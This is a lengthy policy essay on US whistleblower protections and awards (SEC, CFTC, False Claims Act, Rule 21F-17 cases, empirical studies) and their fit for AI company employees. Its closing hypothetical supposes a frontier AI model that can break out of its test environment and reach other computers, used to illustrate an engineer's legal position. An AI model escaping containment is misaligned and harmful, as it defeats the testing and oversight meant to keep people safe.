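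Others expected a recovery. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). McKessy is now a partner at the firm, which gives him an interest in encouraging whistleblowers. But the 82 preliminary recommendations from 2025 also suggested that more awards would follow.

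SEC whistleblower awards began to recover in the spring. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) lists an award of more than $50 million in April for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, and awards of $20 million and $7 million in June. The SEC awarded about $70 million more between Wang's count in early August and the end of September. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) still thought the agency was "more stingy" than in the past, but saw strong support for the programme.

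### Fewer cases and less money to share

The fall in SEC enforcement is probably a greater threat to awards than strict decisions on claims. The SEC brought 53% fewer new cases in 2026 than in 2023. Less than 7% of the 2026 cases were against public companies and their subsidiaries, which is discouraging for employees of large companies. That share was the lowest since at least 2013, according to Legal 500.

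A whistleblower's award is a percentage of the money collected, so a whistleblower's income depends on the number of cases and the money they bring in. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, says these are "not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement, though he was defending the SEC's enforcement in general. The SEC says it puts quality over quantity, with a focus on fraud and on charging individuals. It also returned about $731 million to harmed investors in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025.

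National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) puts the SEC's winnings in 2026 at about $860 million, excluding sums that defendants had already paid in other cases. The comparable figures were about $2.7 billion in 2025 and $3.6 billion in 2024. If the SEC collected all $860 million and every case had a whistleblower who qualified, total awards would be between $86 million and $258 million. Many cases have none, so a total this size is unlikely to support awards of $158 million a year.

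The effect will be delayed because the SEC often pays awards years after a tip, and enforcement may have recovered by then. Gesmer Updegrove's *Prepare For Battle* (2026) argues that the decline in enforcement is politically unsustainable now that Democrats have won control of Congress in the midterms.

### Commodities, money laundering and tax

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, also pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Its awards have varied even more than the SEC's. It awarded $42 million to 12 people in fiscal year 2024 but made only two awards, worth $4.6 million, in 2025. The number of tips barely fell, according to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*.

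In September 2026 the CFTC announced that it had awarded whistleblowers more than $150 million in two months (Corso, 2026, *CFTC Touts 'Record' Year With $150M To Whistleblowers*). That is about a quarter of the $580 million that A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026) gives as the agency's total since its first award in 2014. In November the CFTC awarded another $11 million to 14 people in a single fraud case and turned down six others, some of whom had failed to provide documents (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case*).

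The CFTC has also adopted the SEC's presumption of 30% for awards up to $5 million, effective October 16, 2026. It expects the presumption to cover about 82% of successful claims, which should give its staff more time for large cases, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026).

31 U.S.C. 5323 provides for awards from the Treasury for reporting money laundering and breaches of economic sanctions, with the same 10% to 30% range and $1 million threshold. The Internal Revenue Service must pay whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what it collects because of their information if more than $2 million is in dispute. If the taxpayer is an individual, their income must also have exceeded $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned.

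### Private lawsuits under the False Claims Act

An SEC whistleblower can do little if the agency decides not to pursue a case. The False Claims Act avoids this problem for fraud against the federal government, such as overcharging Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It lets a private person, called a "relator", sue the company on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* action.

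The relator files the complaint under seal so the government can investigate before the company learns of the suit. The government can then take over the case or leave the relator to continue alone. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

A relator receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not, plus reasonable legal fees and expenses, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025). If a company pays $10 million, the relator would normally get $1.5 million to $2.5 million with the government's help and $2.5 million to $3 million without it. The larger share rewards the relator for taking on the cost and risk of the lawsuit.

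Companies have challenged this arrangement as unconstitutional. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers, alleging that they made patients look sicker than they were to get more money from Medicare. The government did not take over the case, and in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed it. Mizelle reasoned that anyone who enforces the law for the United States in this way is a federal officer, and that the president, a department head or a court must appoint such officers under the Constitution, which none of them had done for Zafirov.

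The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that an officer must occupy a continuing position and that a relator does not. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026), the court reasoned that a relator's role lasts for only one case, nobody can inherit it, and the relator gets a single payment that depends on winning.

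The companies also argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out, so private citizens cannot enforce them independently. The Eleventh Circuit left these arguments undecided and sent them back to the trial court. They may be harder to answer because they concern the president's control over the lawsuit, which the relator's temporary role does not settle.

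Appeals raising the constitutional question have also reached other courts. One is before the Third Circuit, in a case where a jury awarded more than $1.6 billion. The court has referred the dispute to mediation and may never rule on the question. The Fifth Circuit upheld private suits in 2001, but some of its judges now want to reconsider that decision. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed concern about the suits, and the Court needs four votes to hear a case.

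For now, whistleblowers can keep suing, and they are doing so in record numbers. They filed 980 cases in fiscal year 2024, nearly 1,300 in fiscal year 2025, and more than 780 in just over the first half of fiscal year 2026. The Justice Department has defended the constitutionality of these suits in court.

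## How does finance law stop companies from silencing staff by contract?

Employees sign contracts when they join a company and often again when they leave, usually to get severance pay. A company could use either contract to have them sign away the right to report to the SEC, or the right to an award for reporting. Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, makes it illegal to use contracts to keep employees from going to the SEC.

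### What the rule forbids

eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* bars "any action to impede" someone from contacting SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. Using a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact, or threatening to use one, counts as an action of this kind. There is an exception for certain agreements that protect information about a lawyer's work for a client. SEC staff may also talk to a company's employee without the consent of the company's lawyers if the employee made the first contact.

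The words "no person" cover more than employers. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) lists a case against a broker who would return a customer's money only if she agreed not to discuss the matter with the SEC. A company called Collector's Coffee set a similar condition for its investors and then sued two of them for talking to the SEC.

The words "any action" cover more than contracts. One company president threatened to fire employees who spoke to the SEC during an investigation. The co-founder of another company cut off an employee's access to its computer systems after the employee warned that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. Companies can also break the rule through a compliance manual or a training course.

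### Why an unused clause can break the rule

In most of the contract cases described below, the SEC did not know of anyone the clause had silenced or of any attempt to enforce it. In the view of SEC staff, an action to impede a report can break the rule even if it fails. Asking an employee to sign a restrictive clause is itself an action, and the clause can influence the employee for years even if the company never goes to court. When the SEC (2015) announced its first such case, it described a "potential chilling effect" on people's willingness to report.

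This approach is also practical, because employees who believe a clause and stay quiet are very hard for the SEC to find. If the SEC had to find one in every case, companies would face the least risk from the clauses that silenced employees most effectively.

A company could argue that a clause nobody enforces does not "impede" anyone, because the word means actually getting in someone's way. The companies in the contract cases below all settled, so no court ruled on that argument. According to National Law Review's *Still more whether SEC exceeded its authority adopting Rule 21F-17*, a federal court in New York rejected a different argument, that the SEC could not apply the rule to any "person" because the statute behind it is narrower.

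### Bans, notice requirements and award waivers

| Clause | What the employee can still do under it | How it discourages reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on reporting | Speak only if the company agrees or the law requires it | The employee risks dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of severance pay |
| Notice to the company | Report, but only after telling the company | The company learns who is reporting and can prepare |
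| Award waiver | Report freely, but without accepting an award | The employee takes the same risks for no money |

Company contracts often seem to allow reporting but also require employees to notify the company. The video game company Activision Blizzard told departing employees that nothing prevented them from reporting to a government agency, but required them to tell the company if an agency contacted them about a report. A whistleblower who had used a lawyer to stay anonymous would lose that anonymity by complying. The SEC charged Activision in 2023.

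An award waiver is harder to fit within the rule's wording, because the employee can still tell the SEC everything. The SEC argues that Congress created awards to encourage people to come forward, so waiving them removes a reason to report. Suppose the risk analyst in the earlier example had signed a waiver in return for $40,000 in severance pay. She would have given up a possible $3.6 million award from a $12 million case, while reporting would still carry the same risk to her career.

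### Enforcement from 2015 to 2024

KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement when it investigated complaints from its own staff. The statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject without permission from KBR's law department, and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC reasoned in *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) that an employee who needs the company's permission to speak cannot freely report the company. KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011. Its chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said the company had never stopped anyone from reporting or enforced the confidentiality statement. The SEC had found no evidence that it had done either.

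Monolith Resources is a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska that had 236 employees, according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its separation agreements preserved departing employees' right to file charges with any agency and take part in investigations, but "not the right to recover money". The SEC (2023) found that this removed an important incentive to report. Monolith paid $225,000 and told former employees that the agreements did not limit their ability to obtain an award. The case shows that companies not listed on a stock exchange can also break the rule.

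**D. E. Shaw (2023).** This New York investment firm, which managed about $109 billion, used two restrictive clauses. One, in its employment contracts until 2019, forbade staff to disclose confidential information unless the firm authorized it or the law required it. The firm defined confidential information to include anything that could reasonably be expected to harm it if disclosed to outsiders, which would cover most evidence of wrongdoing.

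The other clause applied to about 400 people who left between 2011 and 2023. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, they had to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had already complained to the SEC had to lie or give up the money, and refusing to sign could make the firm suspect a complaint. Some people who left voluntarily and did not sign would also have had to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it.

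D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff in 2017 to say that none of its agreements stopped them from going to regulators, but the SEC still found a violation because the firm had kept the old wording in its contracts. Someone leaving in 2022 would have been given the release agreement but might never have seen the email. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), the agency knew of one former employee whom the clauses had at first discouraged from talking to it. The firm paid $10 million, more than 20 times the previous record for this rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*.

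**J.P. Morgan Securities (2024).** When the firm gave a client a credit or settlement of more than $1,000, it typically asked the client to keep everything about the account confidential. At least 362 clients signed such agreements, for sums of about $1,000 to $165,000. The agreements let clients answer questions from the SEC but not contact it first. That exception was of little value, since the SEC is unlikely to question someone about a problem it hasn't heard of.

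J.P. Morgan had reported some of the disputes to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, but the SEC (2024) found that this did not make up for restricting the clients. The firm paid $18 million. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said in the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) that the firm had forced clients to choose between receiving money and reporting possible violations.

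In September 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies, including the credit bureau TransUnion and the software company AppFolio. All seven had used agreements that made people waive whistleblower awards, even though the agreements expressly allowed them to file claims with the government. Two had also used consulting agreements that allowed disclosure to agencies only when the law or a court required it, and only after notice to the company. These were the first such cases over consulting agreements, according to *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (Lin, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

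The seven companies paid just over $3 million in total. FX News Group's *SEC fines seven cos more than $3M in total* lists penalties ranging from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare. *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that Acadia had 98 agreements that waived whistleblower awards and another 56 that barred people from filing a complaint with any federal agency.

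### What a lawful exception looks like

Companies can still protect trade secrets and other confidential information, as long as they make an exception for whistleblower reports. KBR's new wording begins, "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me from reporting possible violations of federal law". Employees can make these reports without getting the company's permission or telling it. D. E. Shaw's revised contract also lets employees give regulators documents, except those protected by law or legal privilege.

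The exception has to cover voluntary reports as well as those the law requires, and no other clause should override it. Lin and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend checking non-disparagement clauses, consulting agreements, share awards and staff handbooks too. The code of conduct at Guggenheim Securities, a brokerage, allowed reports to the government, but the firm's compliance manual required approval before contacting a regulator. The manual also said the stricter policy applied if two conflicted. The SEC charged the firm in 2021.

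### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's list shows 12 cases over impeding reports in 2024 and one in January 2025, against the investment firm Two Sigma. The next settlement over such an agreement was with the shoe retailer Foot Locker in May 2026. It was the first under Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). SEC enforcement also fell more widely during the gap. Paul Weiss' *SEC enforcement 2025 year in review* counts only four cases that the SEC's new leadership brought against public companies or their subsidiaries in fiscal year 2025.

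About 148 people who left Foot Locker between July 2020 and June 2024, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, gave up their right to whistleblower awards to get severance pay. The company began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some of its templates. The SEC again found a violation without knowing of anyone who had stayed silent (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026). The SEC's current leadership has therefore kept the principle that an unused clause can break the rule, but the penalty was much smaller than in some earlier cases.

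| Company | Agreements | Penalty | Average per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | About 400 releases, plus employment contracts | $10 million | Less than $25,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | At least 362 | $18 million | At most about $50,000 |
| Acadia Healthcare, 2024 | 154 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 | $148,000 | About $1,000 |

Foot Locker's clause was milder than most of the others, and the company had started to fix it unprompted, which partly explains the fall in penalties. Debevoise suggests that $1,000 per agreement could become a benchmark. If it does, the penalty alone is unlikely to worry a large company, although a public SEC order and the cost of an investigation might.

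### What the rule leaves out

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It does not protect an employee who talks to a journalist or reports to another agency about a different subject. Like section 806, it generally does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. Exceptions like KBR's go further by allowing reports to any government agency, but KBR's wording still concerns violations of federal law and disclosures that federal whistleblower laws protect.

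Within that subject, the rule applies to private companies in any industry, including AI. Whistleblowers could therefore complain to the SEC in 2024 about OpenAI's employee agreements.

Only the SEC can bring a case for breaking the rule, so employees cannot enforce it themselves. Unlike section 806, which cancels forced arbitration clauses, the rule's text does not cancel clauses that break it. A company that sues someone for talking to the SEC risks a penalty, but the person may still have to pay for a defence. Employees who have signed a restrictive agreement can send the SEC a copy as a tip, but they then have to wait for the agency to act. Before the Foot Locker case, it had gone 16 months without settling a case of this kind.

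## Do protection and rewards bring wrongdoing to light?

Rule 21F-17, awards and protection from retaliation all depend on employees knowing about wrongdoing and reporting it if the law makes reporting safer or more profitable. Researchers have good evidence that employees know a lot and that money leads some of them to report, but much weaker evidence that protection alone does.

Nobody can count hidden frauds, so a rise in reports could mean that more fraud is coming to light or that more is being committed. Dodd-Frank also applied to all US public companies at almost the same time, which left researchers with no obvious comparison group. The most convincing studies therefore use court rulings or state laws that changed the incentives for some people and companies but not others.

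### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, among others. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud.

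Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves. The media and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The study credited whoever started the chain of events, so for Enron it named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the case may have counted as a media discovery, so the true share for employees is probably higher than 17%.

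The same data give an early test of Sarbanes-Oxley, which strengthened protection but offered no rewards. After it passed, the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that protecting someone's current job does little against ostracism and doesn't help if the company collapses once the fraud is known.

That fall is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which left a smaller share for everyone else. Among frauds that someone other than an auditor revealed, the employees' share fell only from about 19% to 17%. The data also end two years after the law passed. They show no sign that protection helped, but a modest benefit could easily fail to show up in them.

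### Whether money makes a difference

The government pays for much of health care, so employees who reveal a fraud there can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act, which is rarely possible in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. Three of the employees who sued received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

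The gap remained after adjusting for two other features of health care that could explain it, heavy regulation and the number of management layers typical of companies in the industry. But the sample contains only 27 frauds that employees revealed. The percentages are also shares of the frauds that came to light, so it is unclear from them whether rewards exposed additional frauds or merely led employees to reveal some that others would have found later.

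*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) had a larger sample and a better design. It examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that time, three decisions by federal appeals courts made such lawsuits more valuable to whistleblowers, for instance by increasing the damages or penalties available. Each decision bound only the trial courts in that appeals court's region, so the paper could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere.

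Trial courts bound by the decisions received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information was more valuable, although a heavier workload could have the same effect. The share of cases that the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

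This is the best evidence that rewards work, but it measures the effect of improving a reward that already existed. Introducing a reward where none existed could have a much larger effect, or a different one. The paper also cautions that its results may not apply to other programmes, and it does not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits.

### What reporting costs the employee

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. That figure is based on only 17 people. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

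Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases. They give a range because the public record has gaps. They drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, mostly American, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Such lists contain famous cases in which the reports succeeded, so the figures may not hold for ordinary whistleblowers.

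The False Claims Act lawsuits include many whistleblowers who never became famous. More than a third of the whistleblowers in these lawsuits said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These are the whistleblowers' allegations, so Dey and colleagues also searched public records and compared the whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company.

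The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, or 7% to 9%, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. The data showed no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble. But the income data came from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they would miss a loss of salary that did not make someone move.

On average, a whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years, but someone whose case fails can suffer the same loss and receive nothing. The size of the average reward still helps explain why rewards might succeed where protection does not, especially as whistleblowers don't have to prove why their employer acted to receive one.

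### Whether companies behave better

A whistleblower law could also work by discouraging fraud. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had faced none. The companies that had faced allegations then misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively, and the change lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

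The sample was 317 public companies where employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that managers see a complaint as a warning that the SEC may soon look at them more closely. But employees may be most likely to complain when a company's accounts are at their worst, and some of those companies might have improved anyway. The study also cannot detect the effect of reports that never led to an OSHA complaint.

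Berger and Lee tested the effect of Dodd-Frank in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that covered financial fraud. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, fraud against the company's shareholders could count as fraud against the state, and a whistleblower could be paid for revealing it. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies than for companies in which no such fund owned shares.

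The study measured each company's fraud risk with the F-score, which estimates the likelihood that someone has manipulated the accounts. After Dodd-Frank took effect, the risk fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. The state laws had earlier reduced it by 11.5%, and reduced it more where they offered whistleblowers more money.

These are relative reductions. The study combines the middle of its range, 17%, with an estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud at any time. On those figures, Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provision prevented fraud at about 1.9% of large companies. This estimate is rough because the F-score is only a statistical warning sign, and some managers may have learned to produce accounts that look cleaner. The study also does not count the programme's costs to companies and the government.

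### Whether reports lead to larger penalties

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases with and without a whistleblower in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*. Their sources for identifying whistleblowers included 934 complaints of financial misconduct filed with OSHA between 2002 and 2010. OSHA must pass these complaints on to the SEC, so even one that fails at OSHA can help the SEC with a case against the company.

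Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators opened them sooner. The table gives the outcomes that the study's model predicts for cases that lead to a penalty or a prison term.

| Outcome | No whistleblower | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Penalties on its employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
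| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The paper advises caution about these amounts because a few enormous penalties distort the averages. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), used a different sample and put the increase in company penalties at $77 million, more than three times the later figure. The finding that penalties increase is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much they increase.

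People may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavy penalties even without a whistleblower. The study controlled for the seriousness of each violation as far as possible, but an employee may know things about a fraud's severity that no public measure captures. The study also included only cases that reached enforcement, so it gives no information about reports that regulators ignored.

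### Why people report, and when money backfires

Most whistleblowers seem to act for moral reasons. Beri and Baker found moral reasons in at least 87% of their cases and financial reasons in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. In survey answers from more than 42,000 federal employees, moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal did, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*.

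If people report wrongdoing out of conscience, paying them might have no effect or even discourage them. In *The incentives matrix* (2010), the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested this with experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees, comparing four legal tools: rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report, and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering a reward made people less likely to report.

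According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the experiments, money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor and people felt little inner pressure to act. The surveys could vary one incentive at a time, which real laws never do. But they recorded what people said they would do, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would report wrongdoing.

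In two laboratory studies with real money at stake, rewards increased reporting. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that fines for silence and even a simple instruction to report also increased it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards did not much weaken the influence of social approval and disapproval.

Protection did less well in a laboratory experiment reported in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), where it led to more reports, as the researchers had expected, but not to more detection or less misbehaviour. False claims explained only part of this result. *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (Shipman, 2015) describes an experiment with more favourable results, in which strong policies against retaliation encouraged people to report within the company,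 while money did not necessarily do so. Protection may therefore be better at getting problems to a manager than to a regulator.

In an experiment reported in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2020) asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Offering money could reduce reporting, because people disliked being paid to harm a colleague. Reporting a senior executive for fraud is a different situation, where sympathy for the wrongdoer is presumably weaker.

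Scheetz and Wall told office workers and managers about Dodd-Frank's awards and found that this appeared to make them more inclined to delay reporting. Some participants thought that the SEC's $1 million threshold applied to the size of the fraud rather than to the sanctions, which would give them a reason to let a small fraud grow.

### Do rewards attract false reports?

Critics have long argued that rewards encourage people to make baseless accusations in the hope of a payout. Dyck and colleagues looked for this in health care and found a smaller proportion of frivolous lawsuits there than in other industries. But they counted weak shareholder lawsuits, which are only loosely connected with false reports by employees. The rise in settlements that Dey and colleagues found is better evidence against the critics' argument.

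Neither result means that false reports are rare. A reward that depends on a successful case gives people little reason to invent a fraud, but it encourages them to send in weak suspicions, because sending a tip takes almost no effort. The work falls mainly on the agency's staff, who have to read every tip, and on companies that have to answer the agency's questions.

### Do employees bypass their managers?

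Business groups worry that employees will take a problem straight to the government and leave the company no chance to fix it. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends limiting awards to 10% for people who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. It also recommends capping every award at $15 million, which by its calculation would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years.

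Most whistleblowers tell their employer first. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, reviewed False Claims Act cases from 2007 to 2010 and found that 89.7% of the employees who sued had first raised the matter internally. The group has an interest in that result, but Dey and colleagues independently found that larger rewards did not reduce the proportion of whistleblowers who reported internally first. They could not observe complaints that stayed inside companies, so they cannot rule out a change in those complaints.

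In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others had made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, which suggests that managers use the reports to fix problems. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid legal trouble.

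Accounting concerns made up only 0.7% of the reports, and that share declined after Dodd-Frank introduced awards. The decline is the best evidence for the business groups' objection, but it may have another explanation. If Dodd-Frank reduced accounting fraud, as Berger and Lee found, employees would have had less of it to report to anyone.

According to *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), companies that lobbied over the SEC's proposed whistleblower programme had significantly weaker internal compliance systems than companies that did not. US share prices also rose relative to those in Canada and the rest of the world around key dates in the programme's creation, which suggests that investors expected it to do more good than harm.

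A newer objection is that very large rewards could make managers secretive. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is large enough, the worker prefers to report, so the manager says nothing and the defect remains. The model shows that this could happen, but not how large a reward would have to be. In practice, employees also learn a great deal without being told by their managers.

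### Who gets the money?

In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), the law professor Alexander Platt argues that the SEC and the CFTC have come to depend on private lawyers to sort good tips from bad, and that awards go disproportionately to the clients of repeat players and well-connected lawyers. A lawyer who is paid only from an award has good reason to turn away weak cases, so some of this concentration may reflect careful selection. But such a lawyer also has reason to turn away a strong case if the likely penalty is small.

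Outsiders struggle to judge which explanation matters more, partly because much of what they know about the programme comes from the lawyers themselves. *Reforming Dodd-Frank from the Whistleblower's Vantage* (2023), which argues that several SEC rule changes will undermine the programme, draws on interviews with two dozen whistleblower lawyers and two whistleblowers.

British regulators considered American-style rewards in 2014 and advised against them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise banks, told Parliament there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They expected that a reward system would be expensive, would pay only a few people and could undermine companies' own reporting channels.

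The health care comparison already existed in 2014, and Dey and colleagues have since supplied much stronger evidence of the kind the regulators said was missing. The regulators' point about how few people benefit has held up better, since so few tips to the SEC lead to an award. Britain changed course on tax in November 2025, when its tax authority, HMRC, began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax it collects because of their information, if it collects at least £1.5 million.

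### Reports about safety

Almost all of this research concerns fraud. Only a fifth of the cases that Beri and Baker studied (six people) concerned safety violations. Some findings should still apply to safety, because they depend on the employee's position rather than the subject of the report. Engineers learn about a dangerous product through their ordinary work, just as accountants learn about false accounts, and a manager has similar reasons to retaliate against either. Employees are also used to raising safety problems internally. Workplace safety accounted for 8.1% of the reports that Stubben and Welch analysed, more than ten times the share for accounting.

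The evidence on rewards is harder to apply to AI companies. A warning that prevents an accident may lead to no penalty from which to pay an award, and may not identify a violation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing an AI model without following its own safety protocol, which could be clearly risky but legal.

Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether safety reports were right. A settlement or corrected accounts can help confirm a report of fraud. But if a company heeds a safety warning and no accident follows, nobody can be sure that one would have happened otherwise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI, which may make it difficult for an employee to prove a "substantial and specific danger" in advance.

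A badly designed reward could do more damage in safety than in finance. If an employee delays reporting a fraud in the hope of a larger award, investors lose more money, some of which they may later recover, but a similar delay in reporting a dangerous defect could kill people. The secrecy in Nan and Zheng's model would also be worse in safety, because the worker who never hears about a defect is the person who could have fixed it.

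Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that money would matter least to employees who believe a disaster is coming, since they already have a strong reason to speak. They may need protection and someone competent to tell. A reward might do more for problems that look minor at the time, such as a skipped test or a disabled alarm, which employees might otherwise not bother to report.

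## Which general laws protect an AI company employee today?

Employees of AI companies mostly have to rely on laws written for other industries or problems. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of industry statutes, state laws, court doctrines and company policies. Some of these protections are strong, but most cover only people who suspect that their employer has broken the law.

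### One engineer and three warnings

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests new models for a frontier AI company. Three weeks before a release, she finds that the model can break out of its test environment and reach other computers. The model has not harmed anyone. She warns her manager, who refuses to delay the release. A week later she writes to a government agency, and when she hears nothing, she talks to a journalist. The company fires her the day after the article appears.

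The table shows when each of the main laws would protect her.

| Law | Warning to her manager | Warning to an agency | Warning to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | If she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Same | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740, if she worked there | If she reasonably believes there is a violation, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Same, but she must usually give the company a chance to fix the problem first | No |
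| Sarbanes-Oxley, if it covers the company | If she reasonably believes the company committed fraud or broke an SEC rule | Same, if the agency is federal | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | If she tells the SEC about a possible violation of securities law | No |
| Federal contractor statute, if the company has federal work | If the manager's job includes dealing with misconduct, and she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger | Same belief, but only certain recipients | No |

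### The warning to her manager

LawAI considers section 1102.5 the most important existing law for employees of frontier AI companies, because most of these companies are headquartered in California. The section's text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it can be in testing. The company also may not punish an employee because it thinks she might report something in future.

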